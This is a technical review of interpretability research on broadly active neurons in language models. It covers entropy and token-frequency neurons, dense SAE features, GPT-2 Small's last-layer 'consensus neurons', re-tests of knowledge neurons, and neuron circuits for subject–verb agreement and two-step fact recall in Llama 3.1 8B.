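One of the six neurons becomes much more active when a passage repeats. Models continue repeated text very well but can become overconfident when they do. In an experiment where 100-token passages each appeared twice in a row, preventing this neuron from rising above its usual level during the second copy lowered the model's entropy by up to 70%. In naturally occurring repetitions, the reduction was up to 20%. The neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

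This neuron's activation depends on attention heads that find earlier copies of the current text. The activation averaged about 9 during repetition and fell to about 4 when the researchers made the most important of these heads attend only to the first token. When they instead replaced that head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation was still about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to repetition, whatever the text says, so its top passages could be about anything.

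These neurons are the best evidence that some neurons with no apparent topic regulate the output. They also appear to be rare. The six that Stolfo and colleagues chose to study make up 0.2% of the last layer of GPT-2 Small, although the researchers didn't try to count every such neuron.

### Token-frequency neurons

When the context gives no information about the next token, a model's best prediction is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move the output towards or away from this distribution by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Suppose one token makes up 5% of text and another 0.0005%. Their log frequencies differ by ln(10,000), or about 9.2. A neuron that adds 0.1 times each token's log frequency to its logit raises the common token's logit by 0.92 relative to the rare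 one's, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.5.

When one of these neurons in Pythia 410M is more active, the model's predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies. Unexpectedly, the neuron does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

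Like entropy neurons, token-frequency neurons affect the whole vocabulary and could be useful on any text, so they also support the explanation that some neurons respond to generic text because they regulate the model's output. Stolfo and colleagues found token-frequency neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, but examined only five or six closely.

### First-layer neurons that respond to the surrounding text

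A neuron can also look generic because it responds to a concept in the surrounding text, not in the token on which it fires. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found many such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, mostly by analysing the model's weights.

The method relies on six attention heads that spread their attention over a long stretch of earlier text. A head computes a score for each earlier token and divides it by the sum of all the scores. When attention is spread widely and depends little on the particular words, this sum is fairly stable, so Gibson measured it on a single "calibration text" and treated it as constant. The heads' joint contribution to a neuron's input is then approximately

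Σ_i p_i c(x_i)

where p_i is the weight of position i, which shrinks slowly with distance, and c(x_i) is a fixed number for the token at that position. Each earlier token in effect casts a small vote. If 200 tokens have equal weight and four of them are British spellings with c = 10, they raise the neuron's input by 4 × 10/200 = 0.2.

Neuron 704, for example, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The tokens that push it up most include "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "London", and those that push it down include "favor", "color", "mom" and "Texas". It did not fire on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it by reading what activated it there. In British text, such a neuron can fire on "the" as easily as on "colour", so if a tool highlights only the tokens on which it fires, they may look like a random sample of English.

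Gibson set the cutoff to select at least 100 neurons, or about 3% of the layer, which makes this family more common than most of the others. On 1,000 texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the six heads' true contribution. This tests only one part of the neuron's input, with "the" as the current token. The approximation was also less accurate for text with an unusual share of common words, such as the Bible. The labels need some caution too, because a language model wrote them from lists of tokens and was told to leave out neurons whose lists looked like gibberish.

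Context-sensitive neurons show that a neuron that seems to respond to generic text can be responding to a specific concept. But they don't show that each concept has its own neuron, because neuron 300 is another neuron that responds to British English, and at least four neurons respond to programming. The model could be using the neurons in each group together, or each neuron could respond to a slightly different kind of text.

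### Dense features in sparse autoencoders

Some sparse autoencoder (SAE) features fire on a large share of tokens, although they are meant to fire rarely. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined the most active features in several SAEs trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small. The top two were the same in every SAE. One, active on about 40% of tokens, fired more strongly later in a text, and the other, active on about 35%, fired more strongly earlier. Another feature, active on about 20%, responded to repetition, but random examples of its activity looked unrelated.

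Many dense features had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction. The paper conjectures that these partners are training failures that cancel out errors in the main feature. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) instead favours the explanation that an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a feature's activation can't be negative. The two features are then similar to the two poles of a gated neuron.

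Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the model or from SAE training. They took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and found the directions of all its dense features, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. After they removed these directions from the model's activations, a new SAE trained on what was left had very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the new SAE had many dense features. Dense features therefore seem to come from the model's residual stream rather than from SAE training.

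They sorted some of the dense features into six kinds:

| Kind | What the activity follows | Where or how common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph features mostly in early layers |
| Meaningful words | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Middle layers |
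| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | About 20% of dense features in the last layer |
| Null space | Directions that barely affect the logits | About 40% of dense features in the last layer |
| Main component | The direction in which the stream varies most | Usually one opposing pair |

The first two kinds are consistent with structural processing. Some null-space features are consistent with regulation of the output, since removing them changed the model's confidence. For the feature with the largest effect, the change was smaller when the researchers held the normalisation step fixed. Removing the other null-space features had almost no effect on confidence.

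Context-binding features don't fit neatly into any of the six explanations of broad activity. One opposing pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such directions and had a language model judge which topic the continuation matched. When the judge's examples came from the same text, it was unsure in about 2 to 5% of cases for the most successful pairs, compared with 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The features may act as slots that hold whatever topic is current, or they may represent a general property that nobody has named.

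These features are directions in the residual stream, so the comparison with neurons is limited. The position and confidence features resemble neurons that other researchers had already found, but Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features. They suspect some are noisy mixtures of rarer features that the SAE failed to separate. Such a feature would fire often for the same reason as a neuron shared by hundreds of rare concepts.

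## The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small

Surveys of GPT-2 have found neurons that fire on most tokens, but the surveys don't explain what most of those neurons do. Balogh's *Darkness Visible* looks for an explanation in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. It names 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, including seven that fire on 79 to 91% of 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh calls these seven "consensus neurons" because the number of them that fire on a token indicates how much the layer helps the model predict the next token.

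### How Balogh chose the seven neurons

The seven neurons come from an earlier paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026). Balogh computed the linear function that best approximates the layer and used its error on each token to measure how much the layer's nonlinearity matters there. Balogh then looked for neurons whose firing rates differed most between the quarter of tokens with the smallest error (nearly linear) and the 5% with the largest (highly nonlinear). Neuron 2 (N2), for example, fired on 99.1% of the nearly linear tokens and 26.1% of the highly nonlinear ones. Six other neurons behaved similarly. N2123 did the opposite, firing on 0.4% of the nearly linear tokens and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones.

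*Darkness Visible* gives other criteria for the same seven neurons. Each must fire on over 75% of tokens, strongly favour some classes of token over others, and have an output vector similar to the layer's average output on tokens where most of the seven fire. The last criterion can only confirm a choice already made, because applying it requires knowing which neurons are the seven.

The firing rates also depend on how one counts. *Darkness Visible* counts a neuron as firing if its activation is above 0.1 or below −0.1. Because of GELU's dip below zero, any input between about −1.5 and −0.25 also counts as firing. The earlier paper counted only activations above 0.1, and its token counts imply lower rates for all seven neurons:

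| Neuron | Balogh's label | Often fires on | Rate, both signs | Rate, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Clausal continuation | "and", "but", "also" inside a clause | 88% | 78% |
| N2361 | Syntactic elaboration | "that", "while", "neither" | 84% | 72% |
| N2460 | Relational embedding | "an", "into", "per" | 86% | 79% |
| N2928 | Sequential structure | Ordinal numbers and lists | 91% | 87% |
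| N1831 | Discourse coherence | Phrases that continue a topic | 81% | 69% |
| N1245 | Argument structure | "leadership", "validity", "one of the" | 86% | 79% |
| N2600 | Concrete reference | Dollar signs, dates and names | 79% | 57% |

If only positive activations count, three of the seven neurons no longer meet the 75% criterion. With a threshold of 1.0, the average rate for the seven is 23.4%, so most of their firing is fairly weak.

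N2123 is a more extreme case. According to *Darkness Visible*, it fires on 70.9% of tokens at a threshold of 0.1 and on 11.3% at 1.0. The paper attributes the difference to two clusters of activations, a large one around 0.3 and a small one above 1.5.

The earlier paper's figures don't fit this explanation. In that paper, N2123 was above 0.1 on only 11.3% of tokens and above 1.0 on 6.2%. Counting negative activations could account for much of the gap at 0.1, but not for the gap at 1.0, because GELU's negative outputs are too small. For the same reason, a cluster around 0.3 would have to be positive, and the earlier count should have included it. The two sets of figures can't both be right for similar text from the same corpus.

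### What the labels are based on

Balogh labeled neurons by comparing the tokens each one fires on with those it doesn't, and testing whether each difference was larger than expected by chance. N2600 fires on dates and names but rarely on adjectives such as "natural" and "social", so Balogh labeled it "concrete reference".

For a neuron that fires on most text, the words it does not fire on are more informative than the words it does. If a neuron fires on 88% of all tokens and on every "and", then "and" is only 1.14 times as common among the tokens it fires on as in the text overall (1/0.88). But if the neuron does not fire on 95% of the occurrences of another word, that word is about eight times as common among the tokens it does not fire on as in the text overall (0.95/0.12).

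If the labels are right, the seven neurons do structural processing. Most tokens in an encyclopedia article continue a clause or a topic, so neurons that track such continuation would fire on most tokens and still be informative.

However, the labels are weakly supported. The earlier paper labelled N2 "general punctuation" and N2460 "content words", although the words now listed for N2460 are mostly function words. Balogh acknowledged there that the labels came from inspecting top tokens and had not been independently validated. *Darkness Visible* adds statistical tests, but it doesn't test whether changing any of the seven activations affects how the model handles the supposed property.

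The output vectors are another reason to doubt that the seven neurons have separate functions. Six of the vectors point in similar directions, with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.73, so those neurons have overlapping effects on the residual stream even if they respond to different properties of the text. They could jointly represent one quantity, such as how ordinary the current context is. The seventh neuron, N2600, writes in a direction unrelated to the others.

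### When the layer helps and when it seems to harm

*Darkness Visible* compares the probability of the correct next token with and without the layer to test whether the seven neurons predict the layer's usefulness. The table groups 204,800 tokens by how many of the seven fire.

| Neurons firing | Tokens | Average change in the correct token's probability due to the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +0.187 |
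| 1 | 913 | +0.094 |
| 2 | 3,051 | +0.045 |
| 3 | 6,283 | +0.030 |
| 4 | 12,617 | +0.014 |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.004 |
| 6 | 69,625 | −0.014 |
| 7 | 77,950 | −0.020 |

The layer raises the correct token's probability when up to four of the seven neurons fire and lowers it when five or more do. Balogh resampled the passages 10,000 times, and none of the eight confidence intervals included zero. *Darkness Visible* concludes that the layer is counterproductive when all seven fire, and suggests that skipping it on those tokens would save computation and improve predictions.

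That conclusion depends on averaging probabilities. Researchers usually judge language models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. In the earlier paper, removing the layer raised perplexity by 43.3% on tokens where none of the seven fired and by 10.1% on tokens where all seven did, so by this measure the layer helps in both cases.

A small example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose that on two tokens the model gives the correct answer these probabilities:

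| | First token | Second token | Average probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the layer | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 7.9 |
| Without the layer | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 10.8 |

The layer lowers the correct token's average probability but improves the perplexity, because the loss falls more when a very small probability doubles than it rises when a large one drops slightly. A layer that makes the model less confident would have this effect. When the seven neurons fire, the layer must also do something else, because it moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times, and lower confidence alone wouldn't change the ranking.

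The seven neurons are also related to the layer's contribution partly because of how Balogh chose them. They tend not to fire on tokens where the layer's computation is highly nonlinear, so the layer should have a larger effect when they don't fire. For comparison, Balogh drew 1,000 random groups, each with seven neurons that fire often and one that fires rarely. In the real group, N2123 fired on 94.7% of tokens when none of the seven did and on 0.5% when all seven did, a difference of 94 percentage points. The largest difference in a random group was 54 points. But Balogh didn't select the random groups for a shift in firing rate, so this comparison doesn't remove the effect of the selection. Balogh also tested an untrained GPT-2 Small and found no such pattern, which shows that the pattern comes from training.

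The two papers also differ in which tokens none of the seven neurons fire on, probably because *Darkness Visible* counts small negative activations as firing. In the earlier paper, these make up 2.3% of tokens and are often words like "a" and "the" in places where the next token is easy to predict. In *Darkness Visible*, they make up 0.1% of tokens, and 27% of them are paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, after which the model's predictions are unusually uncertain.

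### Large outputs with little effect

The other 20 named neurons supposedly handle exceptions, meaning tokens on which N2123 activates above 1.0. Balogh sorted them into three groups and measured how much each group contributes to the length of the layer's output on those tokens. Balogh then set each group's activations to zero on all text.

| Group | Neurons | Share of output length on exception tokens | Change in perplexity after zeroing |
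|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5, including N2123 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |
| All three groups | 20 | 81% | +2.1% |

A neuron's output can be large without being important. The Core neurons contribute more than half of the layer's output, but removing them only raises perplexity from 31.79 to 31.86. Removing the Differentiators, which contribute less than half of the output, raises perplexity about six times as much.

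Removing the Core neurons raises perplexity by only 0.2% on average, but the effect is larger on some tokens. Perplexity rises by 2.4% on tokens where few of the seven consensus neurons fire, and falls by 0.4% where many do. If a fifth of tokens were in the first group and the rest in the second, the average would be close to 0.2%. The Core neurons therefore improve prediction on a minority of tokens and slightly worsen it on the majority.

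N2123 by itself has no such hidden effect. Zeroing it changed perplexity by less than 0.1% however many of the seven fired, and forcing it on when all seven fired also made no measurable difference. Researchers can use its activation to tell what the layer is doing, but the layer hardly depends on it.

*Darkness Visible* suggests that the Core neurons add a nearly constant push towards common tokens such as "the", "in" and "and", a push that the rest of the residual stream already provides. If so, the constant part of their contribution would be large but redundant. Their firing rates are consistent with this. The four Core neurons other than N2123 fire about as often on ordinary tokens as on exception tokens, which implies that they fire on roughly 90% or more of all text, making them as broadly active as the seven consensus neurons.

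Such high firing rates also weaken the claim that the Core neurons work as a single unit. *Darkness Visible* bases this claim on their overlap, which is the number of tokens on which both neurons in a pair fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. The overlap reaches 0.998, compared with about 0.90 for two unrelated neurons that each fire on 95% of tokens. But two unrelated neurons that each fire on 99.9% of tokens would also have an overlap of 0.998.

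### A possible link to confidence

Earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues offers another explanation for large outputs with little effect. They classified two Core neurons (N2123 and N2910) and two Differentiators (N584 and N2378) as entropy neurons, which regulate the model's confidence by writing almost entirely to directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero. Balogh doesn't discuss this connection.

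Suppose an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 10, with a component of 9.8 in directions that barely affect the logits directly. The remaining component has a length of about 2 (√(10² − 9.8²)), and only that part has much direct effect on the logits, but a measurement of output length counts the full 10. *Darkness Visible* describes N2123 and N2910 by the tokens their output vectors promote, which is risky because the direct effect is so small.

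Stolfo and colleagues also found that N2123 becomes more active when a passage repeats, and that this increase was much smaller when they disabled an attention head that finds earlier copies of the text. *Darkness Visible* describes N2123 as firing when the model "doesn't yet know what's happening", which is hard to reconcile with this result because models predict repeated text very well. The result fits better with the earlier paper, where N2123 fired mostly on tokens followed by a predictable one. When Stolfo and colleagues kept N2123 from rising above its usual level during repetition, the model became slightly less confident. The neuron's extra activity therefore seems to raise confidence there, unlike that of N2378. Gurnee and colleagues had also found that raising an entropy neuron's activation sometimes made the model more confident, and suspected that the mechanism was more complicated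 than their first experiments suggested.

The consensus neurons may work similarly. According to *Darkness Visible*, N2123's output vector has a cosine similarity of 0.838 with the consensus neurons' average direction. If N2123 writes almost entirely to barely read directions, then at least about 70% of the squared length of that average (0.838²) lies in those directions too. The consensus neurons would then mainly regulate confidence, whatever in the text makes them fire. This could also explain why the layer lowers the correct token's average probability but improves perplexity when all seven fire.

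This is only an inference from two separate studies. *Darkness Visible* ablates the other 20 named neurons but not these seven. A direct test would mean-ablate the seven together, with and without holding the final normalisation step fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons.

### The re-test of knowledge neurons

Broadly active neurons can also mislead researchers who are looking for stored facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to find the neurons in BERT that express a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave the model a sentence with the answer missing and raised one neuron's activation gradually from zero to its actual value a. The neuron's attribution score is

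score = a ∫₀¹ P′(γa) dγ

where P is the probability of the correct answer and P′ is how fast it changes as the activation changes. Because only one neuron varies, the integral equals P(a) − P(0). If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.30 with the neuron and 0.22 when its activation is zero, the score is 0.08.

Dai and colleagues computed the scores for about nine phrasings of each fact and kept only neurons that scored highly on most of them, to filter out neurons that respond to wording or syntax. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts of different kinds, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost none (0.09 on average). Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

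Neurons chosen for a fact by activation alone had an average activation of 2.47 on text that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random text. Two facts of different kinds shared almost half of their chosen neurons, and setting a fact's chosen neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by only 1.5%. BERT therefore has neurons that are strongly active on nearly any text but contribute little to recalling a given fact.

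*Darkness Visible* applies the attribution method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh took the 20 highest-scoring neurons. On average, 7.3 of them were among the 27 named neurons, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons, including the consensus neurons N2, N2460 and N2600, were in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts. A neuron that scores highly for answers as unrelated as Paris, Jupiter and the chemical symbol for gold is unlikely to store any one of those facts.

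Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer in 17 of the 20 cases. The average change across all 20 cases was an increase of 8 percentage points. Balogh also copied the top neurons' activations from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's. This failed to transfer the capital in all five attempts. *Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons route information that attention layers have already retrieved.

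The rise in probability is surprising because removing any one neuron with a high positive score makes the right answer less likely. Removing 20 such neurons together could make it more likely only if they interact strongly. Balogh may instead have ranked scores by absolute value. The top 20 would then include neurons that suppress the right answer, which could explain the rise.

The re-test also differs from the original in that it uses another kind of model, examines only one layer, removes 20 neurons instead of about four, and doesn't report the filtering step across phrasings. Without that step, generic neurons would probably appear. The re-test is therefore good evidence that a high attribution score doesn't show that a neuron stores a fact, but weaker evidence about the neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT. The last layer may also be a poor place to look for stored facts, because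 work on fact recall in larger models suggests that earlier layers may have already retrieved them.

A separate re-test by Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, did examine BERT and kept a filtering step. They searched for neurons that express grammatical number instead of facts. They found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Both were about as localised as the neurons for facts and were in the same upper layers.

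Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which is grammatical with a singular noun but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold patterns about which words tend to occur together, and that calling this knowledge is misleading. For several kinds of agreement between determiners and nouns, zeroing the neurons that the method found changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Most of the information needed for the choice must therefore be elsewhere in the model.

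Neurons can also affect which of two facts a model produces without storing either. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined cases where the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. In several models, including GPT-2 Small, removing entropy neurons switched the source of the answer between the prompt and training more often than removing random neurons did. At least one of the neurons that kept recurring in Balogh's re-test, N2910, is an entropy neuron.

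### One small model and one corpus

All the firing rates and labels in *Darkness Visible* come from Wikipedia articles, so the neurons might appear to respond to different properties in code or conversation. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) gives some support to this possibility. It identified 221 tokens on which replacing one MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium with a linear function especially harmed the model's predictions, then measured the harm on the same tokens in other text. The correlation with the original measurements was 0.04 in other Wikipedia articles and −0.06 in fiction. The experiment didn't measure when individual neurons fire, but it shows that a list of tokens can fail to generalise even within one kind of text.

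Nobody has properly tested whether larger models have similar neurons. Balogh looked for the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, but tested neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small. These numbers are arbitrary, so N2123 in one model has no special relation to N2123 in another. In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh also tested the twelfth of 24 layers, whereas *Darkness Visible* predicts that the pattern will appear in the last layer.

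It's also unclear how much the last layer differs from the others in GPT-2 Small. *Darkness Visible* finds no comparable structure in the other 11 layers, although the earlier paper had reported simpler versions in five of them. Balogh also says the pattern may exist only because GPT-2 Small has so few neurons per layer, in which case it would fade in wider models.

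## Subject–verb agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Balogh scored neurons in GPT-2 Small and found that the same few ranked highest for Paris, Jupiter and the chemical symbol for gold. Researchers who trace circuits use the same kind of score to decide which neurons to keep, so a circuit can include broadly active neurons that have little to do with its task. Whether it does depends largely on the baseline the researcher chooses. Arora and colleagues tried two baselines on a subject–verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main result was that about 200 MLP neurons account for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form.

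### The task and how to score a circuit

The task comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The model receives the beginning of a sentence and should assign a higher probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject. Each sentence has a partner that differs only in whether one noun is singular or plural.

| Sentence type | Sentence | Verb | Partner | Verb |
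|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

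For each of the four types, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and another 40 to test it. They sought to explain m, the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They scored every neuron at every token position and kept varying numbers of the highest-scoring ones.

They then tested each circuit by mean-ablating every neuron outside it. Write m(C) for the average of m with only the circuit intact, m(M) for its average in the whole model and m(∅) for its average with every neuron ablated. Then

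faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else intact, so a low score is good despite the name. Suppose m is 5 in the whole model and 1 with everything ablated. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If m is 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

Mean ablation preserves the constant contribution of neurons whose activations barely change from sentence to sentence, so neither score depends on them. If a circuit of 200 neurons is faithful, variation in those neurons is enough to choose the verb form while all the others stay at their averages for that kind of sentence. This doesn't show that the model could run on those 200 neurons alone, because the others still contribute their averages.

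### Activations inside the layer and entries of its output

In earlier work on subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M, Marks and colleagues explained most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 SAE features, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. However, they called any single coordinate of the vectors they studied a "neuron", such as one entry of an MLP layer's output. Each such entry is a sum of contributions from all the layer's neurons.

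Arora and colleagues compared such entries with the activations inside the layer. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries with similar faithfulness and completeness. The difference was similar in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

The difference might be so large because each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B writes a vector with 4,096 entries. If a single neuron tracks whether the subject is plural, its effect is spread thinly over most of those entries, so a circuit made of entries has to include a large share of them to preserve what one activation captures. Arora and colleagues also point out that the activations, unlike the output's entries, have a privileged basis.

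Circuits made of activations were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues scored neurons with a different method, RelP. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly as good as SAE features. The comparison also favored the SAEs, because a circuit could include an SAE's whole error term as a single component.

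The better scoring method alone probably wouldn't have been enough. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) used it on Pythia 70M and still reported about 100 features compared with roughly 1,500 neurons. It followed the setup of Marks and colleagues, so the choice of what to count as a neuron seems to matter a lot.

### How RelP works

The simplest attribution score relies on the gradient of m, which measures the effect of a tiny change. In a deep network, that can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Integrated gradients, the method that Marks and colleagues used, averages the gradient over several steps between the baseline and the actual activation. This is more accurate but takes more computation. RelP, short for relevance patching, instead simplifies the network so that one gradient is enough:

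1. Run the model on a sentence. Record the divisor in every normalisation step, every attention weight and, for every gated neuron, the fraction σ(z) by which Swish multiplies its input z.
2. Treat all of these recorded values as constants. Normalisation becomes division by a fixed number, attention becomes a fixed weighted sum over tokens, and Swish becomes multiplication by a fixed fraction. The model's output on this sentence stays exactly the same.
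3. Work backwards from m through the simplified model to find how much one unit of each neuron's activation adds to m. Wherever the model multiplies two varying numbers, as it does in a gated neuron, halve the gradient.
4. Multiply the result by the difference between the neuron's activation and its baseline.

Holding σ(z) fixed when differentiating Swish makes the gradient times the input equal Swish's output. For example, when z is −3, σ(z) is about 0.047 and Swish outputs −0.14. The ordinary gradient there is −0.088, and multiplying it by −3 gives +0.26, which has the wrong sign. With σ(z) fixed, the gradient is 0.047, and multiplying it by −3 gives the correct −0.14.

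The halving prevents double counting. If a gated neuron's Swish factor is 2.86 and its other factor is 2, its activation is 5.7. Multiplying each factor by its own gradient would give each a score of 5.7, for a total of twice the activation. A path through ten such layers would get a score 1,024 times too large. With the halving, the scores of all the entries of the residual stream at a given layer add up exactly to the logit the researcher wants to explain.

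Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with the true effects of replacing activations, using 100 pairs of sentences in which two people go somewhere, one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for the ordinary gradient and 0.956 for RelP. The researchers added up the scores within each output vector, so these correlations don't measure RelP's accuracy for single neurons. But on a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found the same average error, 0.08, for RelP and for the best method based on ordinary gradients.

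RelP holds attention weights fixed, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing which tokens an attention head attends to. It also fixes the divisor in the final normalisation step, so it should miss the effect that entropy neurons have on the model's confidence through that divisor. A RelP circuit will probably leave out neurons that regulate the output this way, however active they are.

### How the baseline changes the ranking

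The last step of RelP needs a baseline. With paired sentences, the baseline is the neuron's activation on the partner sentence. Without pairs, Arora and colleagues used zero. Two invented neurons show how much this choice can matter. For both neurons, each unit of activation adds 0.5 to m on the singular sentence.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the singular sentence | 2.0 | 0.6 |
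| Activation on the plural sentence | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Score against the paired sentence | (2.0 − 2.0) × 0.5 = 0 | (0.6 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Score against zero | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |

Neuron A carries no information about the subject, so it scores zero against the paired baseline. Against a baseline of zero, it scores more than three times as high as neuron B, which does distinguish the two sentences. Both of neuron A's scores are correct, because it pushes the model towards the singular verb equally hard whether the subject is singular or plural.

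The choice of ablation matters in the same way when testing the circuit. Suppose these are the only two neurons that affect m, so m is 1.3 on the singular sentence. Their averages over the two sentences are 2.0 and 0.35.

| Circuit | Faithfulness with mean ablation | Faithfulness with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A only | 0 | 0.77 |
| Neuron B only | 1 | 0.23 |

Someone who scored neurons against zero and tested them with zero ablation would choose neuron A and find that it explains most of the behaviour. The test would support the choice even though the circuit would contain nothing about subject–verb agreement.

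Arora and colleagues found similar results with and without pairs. Without pairs, circuits made of MLP activations were still considerably smaller than the alternatives, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both findings also held when they tested the circuits with zero ablation. But these results compare units and scoring methods, not the neurons found with each baseline, so the circuits found with the zero baseline could still contain different neurons from those found with the paired one.

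Scoring against zero may also work better on the agreement task than on most tasks. On a plural sentence, the correct verb is plural, so m has the opposite sign. Each unit of neuron A's activation then subtracts 0.5, and its score against zero is −1.0. Averaged over equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, neuron A scores 0 and neuron B scores 0.125. A balanced set of sentences can therefore remove constant neurons from the ranking even without pairs.

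Most tasks don't have this symmetry. In their other experiments, Arora and colleagues explained the sum of the model's five highest logits, again with a baseline of zero. They found 12 neurons, each in a different layer, that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They removed these neurons by hand because the neurons were always active and didn't seem to provide task-specific information. Removing them was a reasonable way to get a readable circuit, but it isn't evidence that they do nothing useful.

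### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

One of those experiments used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced these steps in a Claude model, using learned features similar to those of an SAE. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

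For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each scored at least 0.5% of the total. The researchers read the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had generated for these neurons and picked 23 that seemed particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, which matched those in the Claude circuit: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

Each group was tested by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

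A single neuron could also have a large effect. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. For most questions, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that one neuron can have an important and recognisable role, at least within one kind of question.

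The human selection is a weakness because the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this step. They grouped neurons that depended on similar parts of the prompt and had similar effects on the output, and used language models to write the labels. They then set each group to zero on the Dallas question, where the unmodified model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%.

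| Group set to zero | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "capital city initiation" | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

The first two rows support the two-step account without relying on anyone's choice of neurons. But 22 of the 25 groups tested on this question, including some with labels like "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo", changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points. A neuron can therefore pass the threshold for inclusion in a circuit while its group has almost no effect on the answer. Scoring against zero probably contributes to this, because it credits neurons for activity that would be about the same on a question about any other city.

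### High-leverage neurons in Gemma 2 2B

An exploratory project of about 20 hours on Gemma 2 2B compared the Dallas question with one about San Francisco. It ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the two prompts multiplied by the gradient of the logit difference ("Sacramento" minus "Austin"). Neuron 270 in layer 19 stood out because its activation difference and gradient were both large, whereas most neurons had a large value for only one.

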